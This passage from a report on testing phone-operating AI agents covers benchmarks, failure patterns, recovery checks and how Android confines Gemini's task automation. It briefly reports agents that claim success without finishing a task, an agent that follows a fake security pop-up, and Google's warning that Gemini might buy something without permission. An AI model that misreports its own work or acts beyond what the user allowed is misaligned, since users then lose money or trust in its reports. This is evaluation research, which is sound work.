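Many published improvements are smaller than that. *PACT* (2026) trained a phone model in four ways, and the versions completed 70, 71, 73 and 80 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. The ten-task gap between the worst and the best could be luck. The desktop versions finished in the same order on 369 other tasks, which is some evidence that the best method helps, though the gap there was only 12 tasks. Comparing two agents task by task can detect smaller differences, because both face the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

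The simple formula fails at the extremes. For 116 successes out of 116, it gives a margin of zero, as if the agent could never fail. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which handles this case better. For n successes in n attempts, its lower limit is:

n / (n + 1.96²) = 116 / 119.84 ≈ 96.8%

So even a perfect run on AndroidWorld is compatible with an agent that fails about one similar task in thirty.

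Both calculations treat the tasks as independent, but tasks in the same app share menus and buttons. An agent that can't use the calendar's date picker may fail every task that requires it, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than 8 points. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, error bars that accounted only for variation between repeated attempts contained the true score 17% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Repeating the same tasks many times makes the score more precise for those tasks but gives little information about other tasks.

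### GraceBench: what happens along the way

A verifier that checks only the final state gives the same score to an agent that sets an alarm in five steps and one that first searches through the settings and opens the same menu three times. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraceBench, which is designed to measure this difference. It has 169 tasks in ten apps, most of them Chinese, including the video app Douyin and the map app Amap. The agents operate physical phones and work from screenshots alone.

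The researchers mapped each app as a graph, with screens as points and actions as links. The ten maps contain 2,909 screens and 3,116 links. For each task, they marked every valid route they had found to the goal, so an agent could take any of them without losing credit. They recorded each attempt on video, and an AI evaluator matched every step to the map. A step could stay on a valid route, change nothing, leave the route or return to it.

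| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of attempts judged successful |
| Completion rate | Share of the task's required steps that the agent completed |
| Deviation rate | Share of actions that leave the valid routes |
| Loop burden | Share of steps spent in loops, among attempts with a loop |
| Recovery success | Share of detours from which the agent returned |
| Recovery latency | Number of steps it took to return |
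| Recovery ability | Average of 1/latency over all detours, with 0 for those that never returned |

The nine-step alarm run described earlier shows how these measures work. The agent left the route once, by tapping the + button below the list of cities, and returned on the next step by pressing Back. GraceBench doesn't count the final "finish" as an action, so the deviation rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. The latency and the recovery ability are both 1. If the agent had taken two other actions in the city search before pressing Back, the latency would have been 3 and the recovery ability 1/3.

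Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on each of the 169 tasks, once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step instructions, for a total of 3,718 trajectories. Each attempt was limited to 15 actions. The reference routes average 7.02 steps, but the longest takes 15, which leaves almost no room for a mistake on that task. The table shows the results for the short goal statements.

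| Model | Success rate | Deviation rate | Loop burden | Recovery success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 27.5% | 51.5% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.4% | 21.3% | 61.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 55.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.8% | 21.5% | 71.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 24.6% | 52.0% | 80.4% |
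| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 23.7% | 38.1% | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.9% | 29.1% | 75.3% | 68.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.4% | 46.5% | 71.9% | 61.5% |

Of the 1,294 successful attempts, 663 (51.24%) contained at least one deviation or loop. In 126 of them, the agent stayed on a valid route but repeated itself without making progress. A detour through a menu may only waste time, but the agent could also accidentally like a post or follow a stranger, and a success rate wouldn't show it.

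About 65% of failed attempts contained a loop, compared with 27% of successful attempts with short instructions and 21% with detailed ones. The models also failed in different ways. Half of UI-TARS's actions left the valid routes, while Qwen3.8-27B left them less often but got stuck more.

Step-by-step instructions kept the agents closer to the valid routes but didn't make them more successful. The models completed 639 tasks with the instructions and 655 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because knowing the route wasn't enough, many failures must have come from mistakes in carrying out the steps or recognising when to stop.

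GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate and the lowest recovery success, but it isn't necessarily bad at recovering. GraceBench measures each model's recovery only from its own mistakes. If a strong model makes mistakes mainly on difficult screens, its recoveries are harder than those of a weak model that also gets lost on easy screens.

The scores are far below those on MobileWorld, where He and colleagues measured 77.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. The small action budget, the commercial apps and the different harness could all have contributed to the gap, and the test doesn't separate their effects. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl ran in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy.

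The step labels are reasonably trustworthy. Human experts independently labelled 3,487 of the steps, and their agreement with the AI labels ranged from 0.77 for recoveries to 0.87 for loops on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts didn't check the labels for overall success, so the success rates are less well supported than the measures of deviation and looping.

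### Why small errors add up, and how recovery helps

An agent that gets 97% of its steps right seems reliable, but its errors compound in the same way as the missed taps discussed earlier. If they are independent and never corrected, the chances of finishing tasks of about AndroidWorld's and MobileWorld's average lengths are:

14 steps: 0.97¹⁴ ≈ 65%

28 steps: 0.97²⁸ ≈ 43%

To complete 90% of 28-step tasks under these assumptions, the agent would need to get 99.6% of its steps right.

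Most errors on a phone aren't final, though. A wrong menu has a Back button, and a wrong letter can be deleted. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 3% of steps but puts 70% of them right. Only 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9% of steps then ruin the attempt:

14 steps: 0.991¹⁴ ≈ 88%

28 steps: 0.991²⁸ ≈ 78%

Better recovery raises the calculated success rate over 28 steps from 43% to 78%, although the agent is no more accurate than before. The calculation is slightly too optimistic because it ignores the step limit. Each recovery takes at least two extra actions, one to undo the mistake and one to take the right step. MobileWorld's 50-step limit allows several recoveries, but a simple AndroidWorld task may allow only a few.

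*AndroidFlux* tests recovery more directly than GraceBench by starting agents at the point of a first error. The agent MobileRun recovered in 54 of 80 such cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 27. In GraceBench, 1,301 attempts returned from every detour the analysis counted, but only 408 of them (31%) completed the task. Some probably ran out of actions, and others may have gone wrong later while still on a valid route.

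Agents also tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as Step-GUI did, so their errors aren't independent. *Coati* ran an agent called Artemis three times on AndroidWorld and found an average success rate of 77.6%. Artemis completed 69.8% of the tasks all three times. If every task had the same chance of success, that figure would be about 47%, so Artemis must have been very reliable on most tasks and poor on the rest.

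A person who wants an agent for one particular chore learns more from testing it repeatedly on that chore than from a benchmark average. Ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate extends down to 72%, so a chore where failure can do real damage needs more trials.

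## Where screenshot agents fail: new apps, changed layouts and interruptions

An agent that sets an alarm ten times out of ten in one clock app may fail in another clock app, or in the same app after the user enlarges the text. AndroidWorld can't detect these failures because it keeps the app and display settings the same and never interrupts the agent. Newer tests change one of these conditions and keep the task the same.

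### The same goal in a different app

AnyAppBench, the benchmark in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, tests agents on the same tasks in different apps. It has 100 tasks in ten categories, such as calendars, maps and text messages. Each task runs in AndroidWorld's app for that category and in several others that do the same job, making 520 task-app pairs across 52 apps. For example, an agent told to "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" succeeds in any clock app if an active alarm exists for that time, however the app stores it. The researchers wrote a verifier for each pair and checked that a person could finish the task with the same six basic actions as the agent.

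The evaluation covered 13 agents. Eleven received only the instruction and worked without a separate grounding model. These completed 38.7% of the tasks in the 11 original apps and 27.3% in the 41 new ones, with every app counting equally. The other two paired a closed model with a separate grounding model, and their success rates fell by similar amounts.

The table shows seven of the instruction-only agents. "Inherited" tasks come from AndroidWorld, and the researchers wrote the "added" ones.

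| Agent | Inherited tasks, original apps | Inherited tasks, new apps | Added tasks, original apps | Added tasks, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 48.9% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 27.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5% | 28.8% | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
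| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |

UI Voyager-4B did more than twice as well on AndroidWorld's own tasks as on added tasks in the same apps, as would be expected if it had been trained on AndroidWorld's tasks. But such training can't explain the general pattern, because across all 13 agents, changing the app lowered success about as much on AndroidWorld's tasks (13.3 points) as on the added ones (13.8 points).

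"New" here means new to AndroidWorld. Nobody outside the companies knows which apps the closed models saw in training, and some of the added apps may simply be harder to operate. The results for individual apps support that second explanation. These are the success rates on the seven added clock tasks, four of which involve alarms:

| Clock app | Average of 13 agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a grounding model |
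|---|---|---|---|
| Google Clock (original) | 86.8% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Simple Clock | 68.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Fossify Clock | 65.9% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Chrono | 56.8% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Clock | 40.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Clock You | 17.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% |

Clock You was hard for every agent, so something about the app itself must be difficult. In Chrono and Clock, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed none of these tasks on its own but nearly all of them when another model located the targets, and GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. The closed models could evidently work out the steps for setting an alarm in these two apps, but either they located the targets wrongly or the harness mishandled their coordinates. Part of the closed models' drop may therefore be a technical fault that a developer could fix.

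### Why a plan didn't close the gap

The researchers also tested whether agents fail in new apps because they lack a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each instruction without seeing any app and wrote a short list of sub-goals that would suit any app. Five small agents then attempted the tasks with and without these lists.

| Categories | Without sub-goals | With sub-goals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, files, maps, contacts, clocks | 37.8% | 40.9% | +3.2 points |
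| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars | 18.3% | 14.8% | −3.5 points |

In the categories where sub-goals helped, they added 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 points in the new ones. The measured gap between original and new apps therefore widened from 14.9 to 18.8 points, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true gap may not have grown.

A list of sub-goals such as "open the alarms, add one, set the time, save it" describes what the agent has to achieve, but leaves out that the + button under a list of cities adds a city, or that the alarms open from an unlabelled bell icon. In Google Contacts, where the agents already did fairly well, sub-goals raised the success rate from 48% to 70%. In Simple Contacts Pro SE, the same lists lowered it from 35% to 20%. On clock tasks, they made no difference overall.

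Qwen3-VL-8B accounted for most of the harm in the second group of categories. It fell by 10.7 points, while none of the other four models fell by more than 3.1. A stronger model might ignore a plan that doesn't fit the app, but the researchers didn't test one with sub-goals. Notes about the particular app, like those AppAgent made by exploring, supply the missing information more directly than a general plan.

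### The same app on a different display

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) kept AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and its apps but paired each task with one of 24 disturbances. The pairs were the same for every model.

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The display | Larger or smaller text, a dark theme, landscape orientation, a half-loaded page |
| What follows an action | A permission request, an advertisement, an update prompt, a message notification |
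| Whether the action takes effect | A lost or delayed tap, a frozen screen, an app that hangs |

They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and report that all of them lost between 13 and 36 points. That range needs correcting because the team took the undisturbed scores for the two UI-TARS models from an earlier publication instead of measuring them in the same setup. One of these models accounts for the 36-point loss, and the category scores of the other imply a loss of only about 7. The six GUI-Owl models, which the team ran under both conditions, lost 13 to 25 points.

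Disturbances also lowered the score of a larger model, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, from 67.7% to 43.1%, which is what the 4-billion-parameter version scored without them. The researchers tested no closed frontier models, so their results don't show how much the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would drop.

Display changes hurt the models most consistently. After a change in text size or orientation, a model often tapped where the button would have been in the usual layout. A compact display setting, which shrinks the elements, cut the average success rate of the six GUI-Owl models from 59.4% to 12.5%. The figure for any single disturbance is rough, because 24 disturbances were spread over 116 tasks. A developer who sees such a large drop should first check that the harness uses the new screen size to convert coordinates.

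*VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) tested a dark theme, a tablet layout, a Chinese translation and reworded instructions. The tablet layout caused the largest drops, and many open agents fell to nearly zero. Even the strongest closed models performed inconsistently when the language changed. An agent that works on a phone in English therefore needs a separate test before anyone relies on it on a tablet or in another language.

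### The same app with another person's content

Two people with the same phone and shopping app see different orders, recommendations and messages. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) measured how these differences affect agents by filling simulated apps with content matching different user profiles and giving agents the same requests for each user.

Six open agents completed 47.5% to 53.7% of the tasks, but they completed only 16.7% to 25.8% of the requests for every user. Some of that difference is chance, since an agent that sometimes fails at random will fail for somebody. When the researchers scored individual parts of each task, the agents completed 74.6% to 86.2% of the parts on screens that were the same for everyone, compared with 65.4% to 71.0% on screens with personal content. Picking one item from a list is harder than pressing a menu button, which may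 explain part of this gap.

The typical mistake was choosing the wrong item. In recordings of real phone use, Park and colleagues found that an agent checking the delivery of an order tapped the shop's name instead of the "Track package" button beside it. Another agent, which had to open new messages in a group chat, chose "Discover group chats" although the unread conversation was on the screen.

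Training can reduce these errors. The researchers let a model attempt the same task on two users' phones and rewarded it for the parts that involved personal content. For users not in the training data, its success rate rose from 55.1% to 64.5%, and the share of requests that worked for every user rose from 20.0% to 27.5%.

### Interruptions

Agents on real phones also face interruptions. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) interrupted 152 tasks in popular apps, including Amazon, Weibo and Google Maps, with battery warnings, lost connections, permission requests, update prompts and crashes. Its program waits until certain words appear on the screen and then opens a dialog. The agent's choice affects what happens next. In one map app, for example, refusing access to the phone's location closes the app.

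The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Completed without interruptions | Completed with interruptions | Completed both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 (80.3%) | 104 (68.4%) | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 105 (69.1%) | 92 (60.5%) | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 (69.1%) | 70 (46.1%) | 56 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 (50.7%) | 60 (39.5%) | 37 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 (59.9%) | 41 (27.0%) | 36 |

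With interruptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 32 tasks it had completed before and completed 14 it had failed. A battery warning is unlikely to have helped with those 14, so they reflect the usual variation between runs, as must some of the 32 failures. AgentCPM-GUI failed 55 tasks it had completed before and completed only 5 it had failed, which is much stronger evidence that the interruptions caused the failures.

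Many dialogs could be dismissed. An update prompt might have both "Install Now" and "Close", and agents usually chose "Close". Chen and colleagues then removed the option to dismiss, so the agent had to install the update and return to its task. Of the tasks it could normally complete, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96.2% when the dialog had two buttons and 41.3% when it had one. For AgentCPM-GUI, the share fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. An agent that is good at closing dialogs may therefore still fail when it has to accept one.

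In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, a closed model newer than those above, on 35 phone tasks. They ran it in two older harnesses and added incoming calls, notifications, promotions, covered buttons, larger text, screen rotation and keyboard problems. A task counted as done if any of three attempts succeeded.

With Mobile-Agent-E as the harness, GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks without the disturbances and 9 with them. With AppAgent, it completed 14 without them and 3 with them. Because the model was the same, the harness must account for most of the difference, although five or six tasks is a small basis for comparison. The share of attempts free of unsafe actions fell from 100% to 80.0% with Mobile-Agent-E and to 54.3% with AppAgent, so interruptions can make an agent do harm as well as fail.

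Each attempt was limited to ten steps, and dismissing a dialog uses one. People completed a sample of the benchmark's tasks within that limit. But both harnesses completed only 40% of the tasks even without disturbances, far below what current systems achieve on other phone benchmarks. The test shows that a strong model can't make up for a fragile harness, but it provides little evidence about how a current model would do in a good one.

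### Four failure patterns in a log

When Liu and colleagues read through the screenshots, actions and reasoning of failed runs, they found four recurring patterns. In the imaginary clock app, a log of each might look like this:

```
STALE COORDINATE
step 6   tap (900,2160)   "tap Save"            screen unchanged
step 7   tap (900,2160)   "tap Save"            screen unchanged
step 8   tap (900,2160)   "tap Save"            screen unchanged

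UNNOTICED LOST TAP
step 5   tap (880,760)    "choose PM"           screen shows 6:00 AM
step 6   tap (900,2160)   "PM is set, save it"  list shows 6:00 AM
step 7   finish(success)

FOLLOWED POP-UP
step 3   tap (540,1500)   "continue"            Security check, page 1
step 4   tap (120,900)    "tick the box"        Security check, page 2
step 5   tap (540,2100)   "next"                Security check, page 3

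LOST GOAL
step 4   tap (980,200)    "dismiss message"     home screen
step 5   finish(success)
```

A stale coordinate is the easiest failure to recognise, because the log shows the same tap repeated while the screen stays the same. In one run, GUI-Owl-7B had to move an X across a grid with arrow buttons. Its tap missed the Right button in a changed layout, and it repeated that tap until it ran out of steps. In extreme cases, agents tapped the same spot dozens of times. A frozen app produces the same log, but drawing the point on the screenshot shows whether it lies inside the button.

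A lost tap is harder to notice because the list of actions looks sensible. To find one, compare the model's reasoning with the next screenshot and check for a contradiction. In the log above, the model's reasoning treats PM as set while the screen still shows 6:00 AM. Lost and delayed actions did the least damage to most of the models because agents often repeat a tap that had no effect.

Text in the wrong field leaves the same kind of contradiction. GUI-Owl-7B had to create a contact called Hugo Pereira on a screen where smaller text had moved the fields. It put the phone number under Company and saved the contact without checking. In a similar case from D-GARA, the app crashed after GPT-4o typed a search term. The model reopened the app and returned to the search page, but it pressed Search without retyping the term because its history recorded that step as done.

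When an agent follows a pop-up, its log records a series of successful actions on screens unrelated to the goal. GUI-Owl-7B had to delete three recipes, but a fake security message appeared as the recipe app opened. The agent tapped Continue, ticked the boxes on three pages of a security check and ran out of steps before it reached a recipe. This message was an ordinary distraction, but content designed to trick an agent into doing damage raises further problems.

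In the last pattern, the agent dismisses the interruption correctly but then loses track of the goal. It may restart the task, continue from the wrong place or stop. One agent that had to set the screen brightness to maximum dismissed a message notification, ended up on the home screen and reported success without ever touching the slider. These failures occurred in tasks that the same agent completed without the interruption, so the log before the notification usually looks fine. On a handful of tasks, message notifications reduced the six GUI-Owl models' average success rate from 73.3% to 13.3%.

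### Diagnosing and recovering during a run

All four patterns involve an agent that continues without checking where it is. Liu and colleagues added such a check before each action:

```
before each action, answer from the screenshot and recent actions:
    is the agent repeating an attempt that failed?
    did the last action have its intended effect?
    is something unrelated covering the app?
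    does this screen still belong to the task?
if an answer reveals a problem:
    run a short recovery for that problem only
then return control to the agent
```

The same model answers the questions and carries out the recovery, with no extra training. The code also detects a loop when several consecutive steps are identical. Each recovery prompt sets a narrow task. After a repeated or ineffective tap, the model must find another target or another route to the same result. When a pop-up appears, the model must close it without engaging with its contents. If the model has left the task, it only has to return to the right screen, where the main agent takes over.

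In the brightness task, the check found that the home screen didn't belong to the task. The recovery reopened the settings panel and moved the slider to maximum, and the agent completed the task.

The researchers tested the procedure only on GUI-Owl-7B. Failures fell from 60 to 50 out of 116 tasks with the disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them, so the procedure also helps under normal conditions. These results are encouraging but limited, since a difference of nine or ten tasks could partly be luck, and the main results for the same model imply 42 failures without disturbances, not 44. The researchers also designed the four questions after studying failures on these same tasks, so the procedure may help less on others.

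It also needs an extra model call before every action. It could make fewer of these calls by comparing screenshots in code and calling the model only when the screen hasn't changed or a different app has come to the front.

Closing every pop-up is risky, however. D-GARA's map app shuts down if the agent refuses the location request, and its one-button dialogs can't be declined. The agent should work out whether the task depends on a dialog before dismissing it.

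The sooner an agent notices a mistake, the more likely it is to recover. Bu, Liu and colleagues measured this on desktop computers in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), using the GUI-RobustEval benchmark. They collected real mistakes by agents and recreated each one on a fresh machine. The agent under test then took over immediately after the mistake, or one, three or five steps later. Every model therefore had the same errors to repair, whereas GraceBench measures recovery from each model's own errors.

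| Agent | Immediately | 1 step later | 3 steps later | 5 steps later | Mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with a grounding model | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

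The first four columns of figures show how often the agent completed the task, and the last shows how often it detected the mistake as soon as it took over. The grounding model didn't help GPT-5.1 detect more mistakes, but it more than doubled the share of tasks that GPT-5.1 completed. An agent can detect that it is in the wrong place and still be unable to tap the button that would get it out.

Bu and colleagues also found that agents recovered less often from a bad plan or a misjudgement of their progress than from a slip such as a misplaced click. A bad plan can produce several steps that look successful before the problem shows, which leaves the agent with more to undo, while a misplaced click usually shows at once. The same is likely on phones, but GUI-RobustEval didn't test phone agents.

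### Disagreement over causes

Researchers disagree about why agents fail, and even about how to label a single failure. In AnyAppBench, people assigned one main cause to each of 559 failed runs. The label "planning" means the agent pursued the wrong step or stopped early, and "grounding" means it chose a sensible step but acted on the wrong part of the screen.

| Main cause | To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars (333 failures) | Text messages, files, maps, contacts, clocks (226 failures) |
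|---|---|---|
| Planning | 15% | 45% |
| Grounding | 39% | 29% |
| Planning and grounding | 8% | 11% |
| Harness or action format | 23% | 4% |
| App, phone or verifier | 14% | 8% |
| Unknown | 2% | 4% |

Different people labelled different categories, and only one person labelled each run. The difference between calendars, with more pointing errors, and clocks, with more planning errors, may therefore come from the apps themselves or from annotators drawing the line between the two kinds of error in different places.

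Two models also labelled the failures, and they did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same cause as the human annotator 45.1% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.277), and Qwen3-VL-30B did so 36.4% of the time (kappa 0.133). The two models agreed with each other on only 25.9% of 4,525 failures (kappa 0.056). For almost every agent, Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed them to grounding or the harness. Gemini could see every screenshot of a run in its full review, while Qwen could see at most six, which may explain some of the disagreement.

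The researchers put more trust in a simpler split, planning and grounding versus everything else. On this split, Gemini matched the human labels 75.3% of the time and Qwen 68.6%. A judge that always chose planning and grounding would have matched 70.8%, or 396 of the 559 labels. Automated labels can help a developer find runs worth reading, but they are a poor basis for deciding which part of an agent to improve.

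Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElderBench*, found a very different breakdown of causes of failure. They collected 249 phone requests from 28 people aged 59 to 84 and ran 130 of the requests on live apps. They then examined all 63 failures of one agent, AutoGLM, by hand.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request, or kept trying something it couldn't do | 36 (57.1%) |
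| Planned badly or lost track of progress | 21 (33.3%) |
| Assumed an app, account or permission that wasn't there | 4 (6.4%) |
| Misread the screen or carried out an action wrongly | 2 (3.2%) |

By these figures, few failures come from sight or action, yet AnyAppBench's annotators named grounding more often than any other cause. Both results can be right because the tests are difficult in different ways. AnyAppBench gives clear instructions in apps the agent may not know, while ElderBench includes requests such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", which doesn't mention the volume setting. An agent that answers this as a question about sound fails before it has to choose where to tap.

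Zhan and colleagues backed up their labels by rewriting 100 requests as short, direct instructions and changing nothing else. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and those of Qwen3-VL-Flash from 23 to 46. This is better evidence than the labels because it shows that the wording affected the outcome. AutoGLM's successes also rose from 5 to 9 on the 18 requests that were already clear, so vagueness wasn't the only problem with the original wording. The test didn't let agents ask questions, which would have been the natural response to many of the vaguer requests.

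The harness can also change which cause of failure is most common. In D-GARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80.3% of uninterrupted tasks when it took coordinates from the element tree, but 45.3% of the same tasks when it had to work them out from the screenshot. Only the second setup would have produced many grounding failures. DailyDroid's largest group of failures, in which the agent couldn't retrieve an app's elements, also came from how the harness obtained its input.

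### What a failed run can tell a developer

The error behind a failed run usually occurs before the last step. It is better to find the first step where the screen stopped matching what the task required, and to compare the model's stated intention, the action the harness sent, and the next screenshot at that step.

| At the first mismatch | Likely cause | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model named the right button, but the tap landed outside it | Grounding or coordinate conversion | Compare the model's coordinates with the command sent |
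| The tap landed on the button, but nothing changed | A lost tap, or a slow or frozen app | Send the same tap by hand |
| The model named the wrong button | Planning, or missing knowledge of the app | Name the right button in the prompt |
| The model described something the screenshot doesn't show | A misread screen or a misleading history | Repeat the step without the history |
| The request has more than one reasonable meaning | A vague instruction | Reword the request |
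| The phone is in the right state, but the test reports a failure | The verifier | Inspect the app's data |

The log usually shows where a run went wrong, but the cause is a guess until a test confirms it. To test it, a developer can return the phone to its state before the error, change one thing and run the agent again several times. The developer also needs the same number of runs with nothing changed for comparison, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck.

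AnyAppBench compares Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs in the Chrono app with and without a separate grounding model. Gemini completed 90.5% of the added tasks there with the grounding model, so its failures without one came from misplaced taps rather than from poor planning or misunderstanding the app. The comparison doesn't show whether Gemini aimed badly or its coordinates were converted incorrectly.

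## Running an agent on a real person's phone

A wrong tap that would only lower an agent's score on a test phone can order the wrong dinner or message the wrong person on somebody's own phone. A developer therefore has to decide what the agent may do without asking the user. Google has made many of these decisions for task automation, a beta feature that lets its Gemini assistant operate other apps on some Android phones.

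### One dinner order

In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) asked Gemini on a Galaxy S26 Ultra to order food through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini opened the app, navigated out of a dark mode settings screen and searched for the restaurant. It picked the right dish and portion size, added the dish and a free dessert to the cart, and left the payment to Siddiqui.

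Google describes the stages of such a task:

1. Gemini checks whether it can do the job through a Connected App, a service it reaches directly instead of through the screen. If so, it doesn't use the screen at all.
2. It asks for any missing details and may show a plan for the user to approve.
3. The user gives permission for screen automation.
4. Gemini operates the app on a virtual display while the user does something else.
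5. The user completes the final step, such as placing the order.

The user can watch the app in a small window. According to Li's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, the window also shows the current step ("Setting the pickup time") and has buttons to stop the task or take control. If the user abandons an order at the last stage, the food may stay in the cart.

### How Android confines the assistant

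Task automation runs on an Android framework called Computer Control. According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, only assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preloaded can use it. The assistant needs a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which an ordinary downloaded app can't obtain.

The assistant first requests a session for up to six apps, which it uses one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time. If the assistant hasn't used an app before, Android asks the user for permission. The assistant can then open the app on the virtual display, capture its screen, and send taps, swipes and text.

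Li reports that Gemini can't reach the rest of the device from its virtual window. An agent that works through ADB, however, can usually open any app on the phone, and its screenshots may include a private message that arrives as a notification.

Google also limits which apps Gemini may operate. Siddiqui found that Google's servers send each phone a list of permitted apps, with each app's package name and signing certificate. A package name is a label, such as `com.example.food`, that a fake app could copy. The certificate identifies the private key that the developer used to sign the app. A fake signed with another key has a different certificate, so Gemini won't operate it.

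The signature check verifies who published the app, but not the menus, reviews and messages inside it, many of which come from strangers.

### From six apps to 114

The number of apps has grown quickly, although the published counts don't all measure the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Apps | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | Apps supported at launch |
| July | More than 40 | Apps that Google said it was adding support for |
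| 10 November | 106 | Entries on the list in one release of Android 17 |
| 12 November | 114 | Entries on the list in the next release |

The six launch apps were Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. By November, the list also had apps for travel, shopping and office work. Being on the list doesn't guarantee that Gemini can use an app. Microsoft Word and Outlook were both listed, but Gemini couldn't yet operate either directly.

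Seven of the eight apps added between 10 and 12 November were for Australia and Canada, where Google didn't yet offer the feature. Siddiqui also found the full list on two older Pixel phones that don't support task automation. An early test version of Android had 20 more entries. The list therefore shows what Google is preparing as well as what already works.

Gemini can operate only the apps on a list, and whether an app is listed can matter more to the user than Gemini's skill. The list includes Zomato and the grocery app Blinkit, but not their Indian rivals Swiggy and Zepto.

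Gemini's ability to use food and ride apps launched first in the US and South Korea. On 10 November, Google extended it to the UK, India and Japan for adults with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*).

### What happened in everyday use

*Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) describes trying Gemini in three apps. In Uber, Gemini compared the options for a trip to the airport and reported that the prices included no surge charge. It also filled a grocery cart in Blinkit and repeated an old coffee order in Zomato, but those two jobs took some back-and-forth.

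林 (2026), in *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦*, a Taiwanese report on Singh's test, lists the errors:

| Request | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Reorder a coffee | Gemini added everything from the old order |
| Schedule an order | It swiped the time wheel too far |
| Buy groceries | It chose some wrong items and some unwanted substitutes |

The time wheel error is the picker problem described earlier. The other two errors involve choices the request left open. Singh got the right groceries after telling Gemini to follow past purchases. For the coffee, 林 suggests asking for one coffee from the last order and nothing else, and having the agent check with the user if it is out of stock.

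Gemini can also be slow. techyes' *Gemini task automation uber doordash hands on*, a copy of a March 2026 test from The Verge, describes a dinner order that took about nine minutes. Gemini correctly added two half portions of chicken to make a full one, but had trouble finding a side of greens that was already on the screen. A person could probably have ordered faster. The delay matters less if Gemini works in the background, as it does by default, than if the user has to watch for mistakes.

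These tests show the kinds of errors a user may see, but they can't provide a success rate because each is one person's experience with a handful of tasks.

### When to ask and when to hand over

Google divides the work between Gemini and the user according to the action:

| Action | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Search, compare prices, fill a cart | Gemini, once it has permission to use the app |
| Message a driver, change a delivery address | Gemini, after asking the user to confirm |
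| Sign in, create an account, enter a password or card number | The user, after taking control |
| Place the order or confirm the ride | The user |

These divisions are sensible because a wrong item in a cart is easy to remove, while a message can't easily be unsent and a changed address may send a food order to the wrong house. Setting an alarm needs no confirmation because a mistake is easy to correct. An agent that asked about every tap would save the user little work, and the user might start approving requests without reading them.

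Android's permission dialog covers a whole app, so permission to use Zomato covers both reading a menu and changing the address. Gemini itself has to recognise that an action is sensitive and stop. Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask, and warns that it might complete a purchase without permission. Google also holds the user responsible for the result.

A developer can make the stop more reliable by putting it in the harness:

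```
if the action could pay, send, delete or change an address:
    pause the agent
    take a new screenshot
    show the user the item, amount and recipient from the app
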